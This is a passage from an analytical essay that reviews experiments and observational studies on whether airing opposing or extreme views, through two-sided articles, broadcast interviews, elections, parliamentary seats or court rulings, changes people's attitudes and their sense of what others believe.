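Reading the other side's reasons can also change what people think of their opponents. Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to opposing reasons reduces negative impressions of ideological opponents*, found that people think their opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons for their positions. The more strongly participants believed this, the more likely they were to say that their opponents lacked intelligence and moral character. Participants who read arguments for the opposing position formed better impressions of the people who held it.

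This finding is about how participants judged people, and doesn't show that their own positions changed. A reader might assume that everyone who defends an employer's right to hire by race hates black people, then read the libertarian argument and realize that some of its defenders find the practice contemptible and object only to the law against it. She would think better of those people, with good reason, and still say that employers may not hire by race.

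Critics could reply that respect for opponents is a kind of legitimacy. It is, but whether granting it is a mistake depends on who receives it. An employer who simply dislikes black applicants can borrow the libertarian's argument. A reader who extends her new respect to him is too generous, because the argument in the article isn't why he acts as he does. A two-sided presentation usually gives the best reasons for a position, which may not be most of its supporters' reasons.

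The topic probably matters too. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of ways to reduce hostility between parties, describes an experiment of this kind on standardized tests in primary schools, compulsory body cameras for police, and animal testing. After participants said which side they were on, some read reasons against their position, some read reasons for it, and others were a control group. A person can easily discover that opponents on such questions have better reasons than she thought. If Hand is right that some moral positions are rationally indefensible, reading the case for one of them could confirm a reader's low opinion of its supporters.

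The political scientist Diana Mutz has made the best-known case that hearing opponents' reasons is beneficial. In work published in 2002, she linked awareness of those reasons to *political tolerance*, the willingness to uphold the civil liberties of groups one dislikes. This tolerance requires even less than respect, since a person can defend a racist group's right to march and still despise its members.

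Mutz based her argument partly on a 1996 survey, and she asked the same questions again before the 2020 election. *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025) reports that the average number of people with whom Americans talked about politics rose from 1.66 to 2.01. Nearly all of the increase came from people who agreed with them. They had about as many discussion partners from the other side as in 1996, yet political tolerance had fallen by about 9%.

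Mutz looked again at both surveys and found that the number of allies people talked to predicted their tolerance better than the number of opponents did. People who talked to more allies were less tolerant. She writes that her earlier emphasis on talking with opponents "appears to have been misplaced," and that the overall mix of allies and opponents seems to matter more. She also warns that intolerant people may simply seek out allies.

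This weakens the case for expecting one balanced article to make readers more tolerant. Such an article may still help someone who hears only her own side's reasons, and there seem to be more such people now. Americans could give more reasons for their own views than for opposing ones, and that gap more than doubled between the surveys. But more exposure to opponents may also make people less politically active. Mutz found that people whose discussion partners mostly agreed with them were more likely to vote, and she had argued earlier that opposing arguments discourage political action by creating uncertainty. If so, a reader could become more tolerant of people who defend discrimination and also less likely to campaign against it.

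### Moral reasons and practical ones

A writer who presents two sides must also decide which kind of reasons to give. For example, the case for letting employers hire by race could rest on a moral right to property or on the cost of enforcing a ban. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tested whether this choice affects moral conviction.

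Three experiments included a total of 4,756 Americans. The first was about technology for crime surveillance, and the other two were about algorithms that help employers choose whom to hire. Some participants read moral arguments against the technology, such as that it could harm people or treat them unfairly. Others read that it was expensive and inefficient. A control group read only a neutral description.

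Moral and practical arguments reduced support for the technology by similar amounts (*d* between 0.42 and 0.78). Moral arguments raised moral conviction in every experiment (*d* between 0.16 and 0.55), while practical arguments lowered it slightly, by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The 0.10 reduction was not quite statistically significant.

In the third experiment, the practical arguments also made people more certain of their position (*d* = 0.20). A person can therefore become surer that something is a bad idea while caring less about it morally. Participants also played a bargaining game for money against someone they believed held the opposite view. Those who had read moral arguments offered less of a compromise than the control group (*d* = 0.16), but practical arguments made no significant difference.

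This points to a form of legitimization that asking readers whether they agree would not reveal. For example, an article might treat racial hiring as a dispute about efficiency, with one side claiming that diverse firms earn more and the other denying it. A reader might still oppose racial hiring after reading it but be more inclined to think of it as bad business than as a wrong, so that her opposition would depend on the profit figures.

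However, the effect may be small on readers who already see racial hiring as wrong. Few people had settled views about hiring algorithms, and both kinds of argument in these experiments pushed in the same direction. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* found that people whose attitudes had a strong moral basis responded more to moral counterarguments than to practical ones. For most readers, then, an appeal to the owner's rights would probably be a more persuasive defense of racial hiring than an appeal to his profits.

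When race is involved, some people refuse to consider practical reasons at all. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 199 students about an insurance executive whose company faced many more claims in some towns than in others. Racial liberals, identified by a questionnaire, were more opposed to charging higher prices in the risky towns if they learned the residents were mostly black. They were no more likely than other students to dispute the figures, but they were more likely to say the company should not use them even if they were true.

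In another experiment, students set a price for a customer in a risky area and then learned that most of its residents were black. Liberals cut their price by an average of $190, compared with $22 among everyone else. Explaining the business case more clearly probably wouldn't persuade people who respond this way, because they already accept its facts and reject it on moral grounds.

### What the source may lose

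Tetlock and colleagues also studied how people judge someone who merely considers the wrong option. They call a value *sacred* if a community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods such as money. A *taboo trade-off* is between a sacred value and an ordinary good, while a *tragic trade-off* is between two sacred values.

Researchers told 228 people about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, he could pay for a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy named Johnny or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs. In another, he had to choose whether to give the only available liver to Johnny or another sick boy. The story said that Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and took a long time. Participants' average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, depended on how long he had thought as well as on what he chose.

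| Robert's decision | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he decided slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of keeping the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Kept the money instead of saving Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saved Johnny instead of the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saved the other boy instead of Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

In one experiment, participants read about Robert, who saved Johnny at a hospital's expense, a choice most people think is right. Participants were more than twice as outraged at Robert when he thought for a long time before deciding as when he decided quickly. They were also readier to see him punished or dismissed, or to end a friendship with him. This fits Elizabeth Anscombe's view that anyone who treats certain acts as open to question has already gone wrong. But when Robert had to choose between two children, participants thought better of him if he took his time.

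Readers might react either way to a newspaper that presents two sides, depending on the question. Those who think racial hiring is beyond debate could see a two-sided article about it as a taboo trade-off, and think less of the newspaper for treating the matter as difficult. On affirmative action, where many people see two serious values in conflict, the same format could make the newspaper look thoughtful. But Robert had the power to decide whether a child lived, and the story said he found the choice hard, whereas a journalist who describes other people's disagreement makes no such decision and may not have hesitated.

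People can also be outraged by someone who only tolerates a view they object to. In an earlier experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about buying and selling things such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt a child. They also asked how the students would react to a student representative who refused to oppose funding for a group that had invited a speaker in favor of selling adoption rights. Students who were angrier about the sales tended to react more harshly to the representative, although the correlation was modest (0.36). Libertarians were hardly bothered by the sales, so a source must lose more standing with some audiences than with others.

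In the same experiment, some students considered these sales before saying whether they would volunteer to help defeat a proposal to legalize selling adoption rights, and others considered them afterward. Among liberals, average willingness to volunteer was 5.68 out of 7 for those who had already considered the sales and 4.35 for those who had not. Conservatives showed a similar difference. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that students may have felt tainted by the idea, or may have come to see its supporters as more powerful than they had supposed. If the second explanation is right, hearing about a view strengthened opposition by making the view seem more threatening. However, the students reported only their intentions, and many people who say they will volunteer never do.

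More recent studies examine how people judge political allies who listen to the other side. *Seek and Ye Shall Be Fine* reports that people generally like allies who try to understand opponents' views (*d* = 0.83 across 4,231 participants), because such allies seem tolerant, cooperative and rational. But people like these allies less the more the allies seem to validate views that people consider illegitimate. According to The Psychologist, participants no longer preferred such an ally if he wasn't committed to their shared ideals.

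Stafford's *The costs of being open-minded* describes an experiment that found the opposite reaction to listening. Participants read about John, who came across the social media profile of someone from the opposing party. They rated John much more favorably if he blocked the profile than if he followed it to engage with the person's perspective. The preference was stronger among participants who saw members of that party as more immoral. Following a stranger's profile may look more like support than trying to understand an opponent does, which could partly explain why the other studies found otherwise.

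If readers trust a newspaper less for presenting two sides of a question they consider closed, the newspaper can add less credibility to either side. That would weaken Levy's argument that a respected host raises the standing of the views it presents. But the readers most likely to lose trust are those who find one of the views outrageous, and they were the least likely to accept that view anyway. The employer who privately prefers white applicants has no reason to trust a newspaper less for treating his preference as debatable.

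## Experiments on giving extreme views airtime

Experiments on moral arguments mostly give people a text to read, whereas complaints about *platforming*, which means giving someone who holds a view airtime or space in an established outlet, are usually about a person speaking to an audience. In *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views*, Bolet and Foos (2025) used recordings of two real interviews in which far-right activists talked about Muslims, refugees and Africans. Their experiments come close to testing the critics' claim because the views concern whole groups of people, and because Bolet and Foos asked participants both what they believed and what they thought other people believed.

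### Two activists and a weather report

In September 2018, Sky News in Britain interviewed Tommy Robinson, a co-founder of the English Defence League, a street movement hostile to Islam. Robinson wanted a temporary halt to mosque building and a travel ban like Donald Trump's, and he linked refugees to rape and terrorism. The interviewer challenged him several times. A month earlier, Sky News Australia had interviewed Blair Cottrell, former leader of the far-right United Patriots Front. Cottrell wanted to keep out immigrants who were culturally unlike Australians, and he associated rising crime with African gangs. His interviewer raised no objection and wished him luck. Within hours the channel removed the interview from its repeats and online pages, and later apologized.

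Bolet and Foos played edited audio from these interviews to nationally representative samples of 5,482 British and 5,062 Australian adults. Each British participant heard one of three recordings, chosen at random:

- a weather report
- an uncritical interview with Robinson, from which the interviewer's challenges had been cut
- a critical interview, which kept the challenges

Australians heard, at random, either a weather report or the uncritical interview with Cottrell. The recordings lasted about two minutes, and participants could not skip ahead. A presenter also told them, again at random, that the recording came from either Sky News or the presenter's own YouTube channel.

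Afterward, participants rated how much they agreed with statements based on what the activist had said. They also estimated what percentage of their country's population agreed with each one (perceived prevalence). Two of the Australian statements were "Australia should not allow people from Africa to come to the country" and "African gangs are responsible for the rise of criminality in Australia." The other two were that a country should accept only groups culturally similar enough to its people, and that it should tolerate only skilled migrants.

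### Agreement and perceived prevalence

The uncritical interviews raised average agreement by about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in both countries, compared with the weather report. Perceived prevalence rose by 6 points in Britain and by 2 or 3 in Australia. Each figure has a standard error of about 1 point, so the true effect probably lies within 2 points of it. These effects are small by the usual convention (*d* between 0.16 and 0.22).

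After the critical interview, British participants agreed with Robinson's statements no more than people who had heard the weather report. But their average estimate of how many others agreed was 2 percentage points above the weather group's 34%. Bolet and Foos conclude that a tough interviewer can fight extreme ideas "to a draw" but not defeat them, and that interviews make such ideas seem more popular even when they persuade nobody.

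That last finding is the least certain of the main results, because a rise of 2 points with a standard error of about 1 point is barely distinguishable from zero. It also doesn't show that listeners overestimated support for Robinson's views, since nobody compared their estimates with the true share.

The Australian figure for perceived prevalence may also be unreliable. Bolet and Foos ran that experiment in December 2020 and again in March 2022, and average estimates differed by 48 percentage points between the two rounds. Public opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in fifteen months, so the two rounds may have recorded answers on different scales. Among people in the second round who passed an attention check, the interview raised estimates by 5 points, close to the British result.

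*Media platforming and the normalisation of extreme right views* (Bolet and Foos, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the British results for each statement. The table shows the change in points compared with the weather report, adjusted for participants' age, education, politics and other characteristics. The standard errors are again about 1 point.

| Statement | Agreement, uncritical | Agreement, critical | Perceived prevalence, uncritical | Perceived prevalence, critical |
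|---|---|---|---|---|
| The UK should not continue building mosques | +3 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| The UK should have a travel ban on refugees from Muslim-majority countries | +3 | −1 | +4 | 0 |
| A travel ban would have prevented terrorist attacks in Europe | +4 | 0 | +6 | +2 |
| A travel ban would have prevented women and girls from being raped | +5 | +1 | +10 | +4 |
| Most Muslim refugees are terrorists | +3 | +1 | +4 | +3 |

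The first two statements, on mosques and the travel ban, say what the country should do, which makes them closer to moral questions. The other three make claims of fact. The critical interview had no detectable effect on either outcome for the first two statements. Perceived prevalence rose significantly after it only for the last two, about rape and about refugees being terrorists. So the finding that critical questioning still causes some "normalization" depends on the factual claims.

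The interviewer's choice of challenges may explain this. He asked whether stopping mosques would restrict people's freedom to worship and whether the travel ban was fair, which showed listeners that somebody objected on principle. When Robinson said that over 90% of rapes in Sweden were by immigrants, the interviewer asked for his source but gave no correct figure. Listeners may also have had some idea already of how popular a travel ban was, while many had probably never wondered how many people think it would prevent rape. Five statements are too few to tell these explanations apart.

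### What differed between the two British interviews

Bolet and Foos attribute the difference between the two versions to the interviewer's challenges. But the transcripts show the introductions also differed. In the uncritical version, the presenter said supporters called Robinson an idealist and a patriot, while others called him a neo-Nazi and a thug. The critical version left out the supporters' description and added that he was known for "not always getting his facts right."

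The introduction to the uncritical interview presents two sides of Robinson, though not of his views. The critical version adds a sentence resembling the warnings about false balance that reduced the effect of vaccine denial in Schmid and colleagues' experiments. Some of the difference in agreement may come from what listeners heard before Robinson spoke. An experiment that paired each introduction with each interview could separate their effects.

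Participants' judgments of the facts changed along with their agreement. They rated the accuracy of two claims, that most Muslim refugees are terrorists and that immigrants commit almost 90% of rapes in Sweden. The average rating was 3.24 on a ten-point scale after the weather report. The uncritical interview raised it by 0.25 and the critical one lowered it by 0.15. Robinson may have persuaded people mainly by telling them things that would support a travel ban if they were true. Bolet and Foos can't establish that order, because people who came to like the ban could then have become more willing to believe the claims.

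This makes the results harder to apply to the hiring question. The owner's argument contains no statistic to check. It might persuade fewer people than Robinson's claims did, since it gives them no alarming new information, but an interviewer can't rebut it simply by asking for a source.

### Ratings of the activists

Participants also judged whether the activist was respectable. The published figures for those told that the recording came from Sky News were as follows.

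| Activist and recording | Respectable | Not respectable | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson, weather report | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Robinson, uncritical interview | 34% | 60% | 6% |
| Robinson, critical interview | 27% | 68% | 5% |
| Cottrell, weather report | 9% | 4% | 87% |
| Cottrell, uncritical interview | 48% | 37% | 15% |

Most British participants already had an opinion of Robinson, and hearing him speak made it worse on average. The uncritical interview somewhat increased support for his ideas, even as more people came to see him as not respectable. Researchers who asked only about Robinson would have concluded that the interview backfired.

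Cottrell was almost unknown, and after two minutes of friendly questions nearly half the listeners thought him respectable, even though the introduction had mentioned that some people call him a neo-Nazi. The working paper said his rating fell. It did fall among people who gave an opinion, from 69% respectable to 56%, but only 13% of those who heard the weather report had an opinion. The published article counts the "don't knows," and on that count Cottrell gained both admirers and detractors. An editor deciding whether to interview an obscure extremist should probably give more weight to Cottrell's case than to Robinson's.

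Bolet and Foos found no reliable difference in listeners' agreement with the activists' views, or in how common they thought those views were, between those told the interview came from Sky News and those told it came from a stranger's YouTube channel. They had expected Sky News to help the activists more, as Levy's argument that a respected host lends a speaker credibility suggests. Cottrell even came off slightly worse when listeners thought he was on Sky News. Bolet and Foos conclude that the interviews influenced listeners by exposing them to the views, not through any standing the channel added.

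That is evidence against legitimization in the literal sense, but the test was weak. British participants rated Sky News at 3.6 out of 5 for trustworthiness and YouTube channels at 2.9, and the gap was even smaller in Australia. Only a presenter's announcement at the start and end identified the source. Every activist appeared with some kind of host, so the comparison would not show any small amount of credibility that all interviews confer. A university lecture invitation, which is closer to what Levy had in mind, could still have a larger effect.

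### Persuasion or permission

The interviews might have changed people's minds or only freed them to admit what they already thought. If they only freed people to admit it, the effect should have appeared mainly among those who already leaned toward the activists' views. Bolet and Foos had asked participants beforehand about matters such as obedience, the death penalty and respect for traditional values. The effect on agreement looked somewhat larger among people who gave more authoritarian answers, but the difference was not statistically significant, and liberal participants did not move away from the activists' views. Bolet and Foos take this as a sign that the interviews persuaded people.

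They are probably right about the survey, which was anonymous and gave people little reason to hide their opinions. For the same reason, it provides little evidence on whether such an interview would free people to speak up at work. None of the main outcomes measured how acceptable it was to voice the views.

The weather report also doesn't mention the subject, so the effect may come from the activist's arguments or the mere mention of his views as easily as from the format. The uncritical interview is one-sided, because nobody states the opposing view. In older framing experiments that Bolet and Foos cite, a one-sided argument moved opinion, while two equally strong opposing arguments tended to cancel out. Bolet and Foos's own results fit that pattern, since agreement rose when Robinson spoke unopposed but not when the interviewer argued back.

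A neutral article on racial hiring would differ from both recordings. Like the critical interview, it would state the opposing view, but it would not have an interviewer whose questions show that he finds the position objectionable. From these data, I can only guess that such an article would change readers' agreement with the position little and perhaps slightly raise their estimate of how many people hold it.

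### Whether the appearance matters more than the questions

Thompson and Sengul (2025), in *The platforming is the point*, argue that journalists have helped the far right despite good intentions. They base this on a review of research and on two prominent interviews, one with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and one with Marjorie Taylor Greene, a politician who supported Trump. They draw on Whitney Phillips's idea of the "oxygen of amplification," that extremists need attention to grow and even hostile coverage supplies it. As their title suggests, guests get what they want by appearing, however hard the questions are.

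The British experiment supports only a small part of Thompson and Sengul's argument: perceived prevalence still rose by 2 points when Robinson was questioned and given a harsher introduction. Together, the questioning and the introduction removed the whole 4-point effect on agreement and about two thirds of the effect on perceived prevalence. They also lowered Robinson's respectability more than appearing alone did.

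They could reply that a guest also wants things a survey of listeners can't measure, such as donations, recruits and material to post online. Bolet and Foos made their uncritical interview by cutting the challenges out of a critical one. Robinson's supporters could do the same, since a broadcaster doesn't control which parts of an interview circulate afterward. People who heard only that clip would be in the same position as the participants who heard the uncritical interview, whose agreement rose.

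In *Long conversations with Bannon and AOC*, the NPR interviewer Inskeep notes that fans of Bannon and fans of the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez both widely shared his interviews with them. Some progressives had condemned NPR for talking to Bannon at all. Inskeep answers that people who complain of "platforming" and "normalizing" assume that all news is propaganda and that a news organization should cover only people who share their point of view.

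Inskeep is right that news organizations have reasons to interview people whose views they reject, especially people with influence over a government. But a critic can still claim that these interviews make the views seem more common to the audience, whatever the journalist intended. The experiments give Inskeep better support on a practical point, since they suggest that a journalist who interviews an extremist can prevent most of the harm by arguing back.

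### Extreme proposals and the apparent center

People who talk about the Overton window often predict instead that airing an extreme position helps the less extreme positions next to it. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without anyone changing their mind.

Suppose that policies on racial hiring run from 0, a strict ban on discrimination, to 10, no ban at all. A voter's own position is 4, and she places the current law at 1. A politician proposes to exempt small firms, which she places at 8. The law is 3 points from her position and the exemption is 4 points away, so she prefers the law. An activist then calls for abolishing the ban. The exemption now looks milder to her by comparison, and she places it at 6. That is 2 points from her own position, which is still 4, so she switches to supporting the exemption.

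In six survey experiments on American policy debates, published in 2017, participants who saw a policy from far outside the mainstream viewed the moderate policy on the same side as more centrist and supported it more. There was no sign that their own positions on the issues had changed. In three experiments in Israel, voters similarly saw candidates as more centrist when a more extreme candidate appeared beside them.

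These results support one part of the popular idea, that the apparent center can move. They don't show that the extreme policy became more acceptable or gained support. In the example, the voter may find the activist's demand as repellent as ever, and the exemption benefits because she does. The effect also depends on people's existing views. Someone who already wants the strictest possible ban will reject the exemption however moderate it seems.

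If a two-sided article quotes someone who wants no ban on hiring by race, it could mainly help a politician with a more modest plan to weaken the law. Critics of such articles should worry about this effect. Asking readers whether employers may hire by race could miss it, because their answers might not change.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* reports two experiments on protest movements in which a radical faction increased support for a moderate one by making it look less radical in comparison. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, had this effect, but radical demands did not. Earlier research had found that such tactics reduce support for the group that uses them, so the radicals may lose support while the moderates gain it.

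Radical demands did not help, which is a reason not to assume that every extreme view shifts the apparent center. An activist who calmly sets out an extreme position on television makes radical demands without using radical tactics. The American policy experiments suggest that this could be enough to shift the apparent center, while the experiments on movements suggest that it might not be. One possible explanation is that people compare two proposals on a single scale more readily than two organizations, about which they also know other things.

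Seeing extreme statements can also make people more extreme. In an online experiment in *Extreme Justifications Fuel Polarization*, participants chose between splitting money equally and discriminating against a member of the opposing political party. Those who saw extreme justifications for discriminating did so more often, particularly when many others already did, and they gave more extreme justifications themselves.

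This experiment measured discrimination itself, which most of the others did not. The result fits the worry that an employer will act on a preference once he hears other people defend it. However, the justifications came from fellow participants who had made the same choice, not from a journalist describing a disagreement. Many people also consider hostility toward political opponents normal, so the norm against it was probably weaker from the start than the norm against racial discrimination in hiring.

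## Studies of elections, court rulings and referendums

The employer who hides his preference for white applicants might stop hiding it if he learned that many people share it. Researchers can look for such changes after elections and court rulings, when a whole society learns at once how accepted a view is and people have to decide what to say in front of others.

These events also give people more information than a two-sided article does. An election result shows how many people voted for something and gives the winners power, while a newspaper article reporting that people disagree does neither. So it matters whether people in these studies were reacting to the numbers, to the power, or simply to seeing an institution take a view seriously.

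### Two true statements about Pittsburgh

In 2016, Donald Trump won the Pittsburgh metropolitan area, but Hillary Clinton won the county that contains the city. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) used these two results to change residents' impressions of their neighbors without telling them anything false.

In 2018, researchers recruited 1,600 people from the area online. Half read that Trump had won the metropolitan area, and half read that Clinton had won the county. The researchers then asked each person to authorize a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, a group that wants to reduce immigration. The donation cost participants nothing, and they got an extra dollar for agreeing. The offer included a quote from the group's founder, who believed that European-American culture could survive only with "a European-American majority, and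 a clear one at that."

All participants learned that the results would appear on a website open to other local participants. In the private condition, the researchers promised to post only percentages. In the public condition, they said they would post each person's decision, and mentioned that the survey company had everyone's name and email address. They never said they would publish names, and they didn't, but participants could easily have expected them to.

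In a second experiment, 1,830 Democrats each decided how to split $2 with one of the people who had agreed to the donation. The Democrats knew whether that person had donated publicly or privately, and whether Trump or Clinton had won in the person's area.

| What the donor had read | Residents who donated | Democrats' average gift to a donor | Democrats who gave the donor nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
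| Clinton won, private | 30% | $0.78 | 18% |
| Clinton won, public | 20% | $0.81 | 21% |
| Trump won, private | 31% | $0.78 | 22% |
| Trump won, public | 33% | $0.88 | 8% |

The prospect of an audience cut donations by a third among residents who read that Clinton had won, but made no significant difference among those who read that Trump had won. The two groups donated at almost the same rate in private, so reading that Trump had won doesn't seem to have made anyone more hostile to immigration. It made people more willing to act on that hostility where their neighbors might see.

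The main weakness is that every participant read about one winner or the other, so Trump's victory may have removed a stigma or Clinton's may have created one. Bursztyn and colleagues favor the first explanation because of an experiment they ran around the 2016 election. Before the vote, people who had heard nothing from the researchers about Trump's popularity donated less when they expected someone to see their decision. That gap disappeared after he won, but other things also changed during those weeks.

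After deciding about the donation, residents estimated how many Pittsburgh voters agreed with the founder's statement. In the public condition, reading that Trump had won raised the average estimate by about 5.5 percentage points and donations by 13 points. The interviews that Bolet and Foos tested raised perceived agreement by 2 to 6 points, so it might seem that a broadcast could make many people feel free to speak.

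The Pittsburgh result may not extend to an employer who favors racial hiring. Across both conditions, the average estimate there rose from 43% to 50%, the difference between feeling outnumbered and feeling that the two sides are equal in size. The employer starts out far more outnumbered, so a rise of a few points would probably do little to embolden him. Participants may also have inflated their estimates to justify a donation they had just made.

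People also know that their neighbors have heard who won an election. Someone who reads a two-sided article can't tell whether her colleagues have read it, and a chatbot's answer reaches only the person who asked. She might come to think a view is more common than she had thought, and still expect her colleagues to react badly if she voiced it.

### Why the Democrats were more generous

Democrats were most generous to people who had donated publicly in areas that Trump won. The difference in average gifts was small, and it narrowly missed statistical significance in the comparison with public donors from areas that Clinton won. The drop in the share of Democrats who gave nothing was much clearer.

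Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that Democrats were kinder to public donors where Trump had won because they allowed for social pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 people in an area would donate out of conviction and another 10 would donate publicly to please their neighbors. One in four public donors would then not mean it, whereas private donors would have no neighbors to please. If Democrats had simply found the view less disgraceful once they thought it was popular, they should also have been kinder to private donors where Trump had won, and they weren't.

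The actual donors probably didn't deserve this lenient judgment. In Pittsburgh, people who read that Trump had won donated at about the same rate in public as in private, so there was little sign that anyone donated to fit in. The Democrats who judged them didn't know that the donors came from Pittsburgh or that they had received a dollar for agreeing.

So this experiment shows less than it first appears to about whether voicing a view is acceptable. Democrats may have excused some of the people who voiced the view without thinking any better of the view itself. A two-sided article could have the same effect only if readers concluded from it that people were under pressure to defend racial hiring.

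### Parties that just got into parliament

Many European countries give parliamentary seats only to parties that win a minimum share of the vote, often 4% or 5%. Under a 5% threshold, parties with 4.9% and 5.1% of the vote have almost the same number of supporters, but only the second gets in. *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support* (Valentim, 2021) uses these thresholds to separate the effect of entering parliament from the effect of being popular.

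Valentim measured how willing voters were to tell an interviewer which party they had chosen, by dividing each party's share of the vote in a post-election survey by its share in the official count. If a party won 5% of the vote but only 4% of those surveyed said they had voted for it, the result is 80%, roughly the average for radical-right parties. Surveys do not understate the votes of center-right parties in this way.

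The figure was about half for radical-right parties that narrowly missed the threshold and 37 to 51 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical model, for those that narrowly cleared it. Center-right parties showed no similar jump, which counts against the idea that people simply like to say they backed a winner.

These figures come from 80 party results in 21 countries, and the comparison relies mostly on the smaller number near the threshold, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Valentim also concedes that some of the extra people who reported voting for a successful party may have voted for another one. That would still suggest that claiming to have voted for the successful party had become less embarrassing, but not that people had stopped hiding their real vote.

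Because the parties just above and just below the threshold had nearly equal support, learning how many people voted for a party can't easily explain the jump. Two other patterns support this. The effect looked stronger where the threshold was low, even though a party needs fewer votes to enter parliament there. People interviewed longer after the election were also more likely to say they had voted for a radical-right party that had entered parliament, but there was no such trend for parties that had not. Valentim takes this trend as a sign that people gradually learn a new norm from seeing the party in parliament, whereas they learn the vote count on election night.

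This is better evidence than the Pittsburgh experiment provides that an institution can give a view legitimacy, as Levy argues a university does when it invites a speaker. It also contrasts with Bolet and Foos's finding that the choice of channel made no reliable difference. But a seat in parliament also brings a party money, votes on laws and years of regular news coverage. A two-sided article brings none of these, and any of them might be why the party's supporters speak more freely.

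One of Valentim's two other checks used Britain's UK Independence Party (UKIP), which contested several general elections before it won its first seat in one, in 2015. That year, the share of UKIP's official vote that people admitted to in surveys rose by about 20 points relative to the three main parties. But UKIP also won 12.7% of the vote, so its supporters learned that they were numerous at the same time as the party gained a seat.

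The other check used six elections in which some people answered an interviewer and others filled in a form privately. When a radical-right party was already in parliament, people rated it higher in front of an interviewer than in private. Valentim had expected the gap between the two groups only to shrink, and suggests that supporters may have enjoyed declaring their support. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of people, since they were not randomly assigned to an interview or a form.

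Valentim extends the argument in the 2024 book *The normalization of the radical right*, proposing that radical-right behavior has become more common in Western democracies even though the number of people with radical-right views has not grown.

### Voters who move the other way

A radical party's entry into parliament may also harden opposition to it. Bischof and Wagner (2019), in *Do Voters Polarize When Radical Parties Enter Parliament?*, studied the 2002 Dutch election, when Pim Fortuyn's anti-immigration party won seats about three months after he founded it. Interviewers asked the same people before and after the election to place themselves on a scale from 1 (extreme left) to 11 (extreme right).

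Bischof and Wagner measured how far each of 1,404 people stood from the middle of Dutch opinion and squared the distance, which gave more weight to people far from the middle. The average squared distance rose by about 7%. People who identified with right-wing parties moved right on the whole, and those who identified with left-wing parties moved left.

An assassin killed Fortuyn shortly before the vote, and the murder alone could have polarized people. Bischof and Wagner therefore compared people interviewed before the murder with people interviewed between the murder and the election. The second group was no more polarized than the first, which makes the election a more likely cause. Bischof and Wagner could not separate the effect of the party's entry into parliament from the effects of the rest of the campaign, because every voter in the country experienced both.

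Bischof and Wagner also looked at surveys from 17 European countries between 1973 and 2016, and found that opinion became more polarized after a radical-right party first entered parliament. The entry of Green parties had no such effect. They suspect this is because radical-right parties broke a stronger taboo, so institutional recognition may matter only for views that people had treated as off limits, such as support for racial discrimination in hiring, and not for views on tax policy.

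A person's place on a left-right scale does not reliably show their view on a particular moral question, however. Someone who starts to think of politics as a fight over immigration may call himself more right-wing without changing his mind about immigration. Research on whether radical-right parties change views on immigration itself has given mixed results. Bohman and Hjerm reported in 2016 that radical-right parties in parliament neither increased nor polarized opposition to immigration. Bohmelt, Ezrow and Zur (2024), in *Anti-immigration party success abroad and voter polarization at home*, cite a 2022 study in which a party's anti-immigration messages moved its own supporters toward its position and made supporters of other parties friendlier to immigrants. Valentim, by contrast, found no backlash among left-wing voters, though that test measured how much people liked the radical-right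 party, not their own positions.

If a two-sided article worked like these events, it could encourage people who already favor racial hiring and harden everyone else's opposition to it, so average opinion might barely change.

### When a court settles the question

In June 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. The ruling settled a legal question that Americans were still debating, so it offers a useful contrast with presenting an issue as two-sided. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the ruling.

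People's own opinions of same-sex marriage did not shift over those months. But their estimates of other Americans' support for it rose sharply right after the ruling, among both liberals and conservatives, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, co-written by a member of the research team. Perceived prevalence and agreement similarly did not move together when Robinson faced a critical interviewer.

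Everyone in the study lived through the ruling, so there was no comparison group. People could have raised their estimates because they thought the justices knew which way opinion was moving, or because they saw crowds celebrating on the news.

Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment before the ruling. More than 1,600 people read an article predicting that the court would rule either for or against same-sex marriage, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Those who expected a favorable ruling thought the public was more supportive and were more supportive themselves. The common summary, that the court changed norms but not attitudes, is therefore true only of the survey. One possible reason for the difference is that half the people in the experiment read about a likely defeat, which may have lowered their support. Another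 is that people answered questions soon after reading, before a small change in attitude could fade.

Other rulings have coincided with changes in people's own views, in both directions. The Supreme Court struck down laws against gay sex in *Lawrence v. Texas* in 2003. *Frame Spillover* (2018) reports that the share of Americans who thought gay sex should be legal fell by eleven points between May and July of that year, and the ruling was the obvious event in between. News coverage of the ruling was not openly hostile to gay people, but the ruling may have led people to think about same-sex marriage, which was much less popular then.

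Turnbull-Dugarte (2020), in *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, found a backlash in Israel, where attitudes toward homosexuality became more negative after news of the American decision, even though it had not changed Israeli law. The news arrived by chance during a survey, and the finding depends on the people interviewed before and after it being otherwise alike.

In the United States, anti-gay bias fell after states legalized same-sex marriage. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* reports that it fell faster in states that legalized same-sex marriage locally. Those states may have done so because opinion there was already changing quickly. But people may also accept a decision more readily from their own legislature than from outside.

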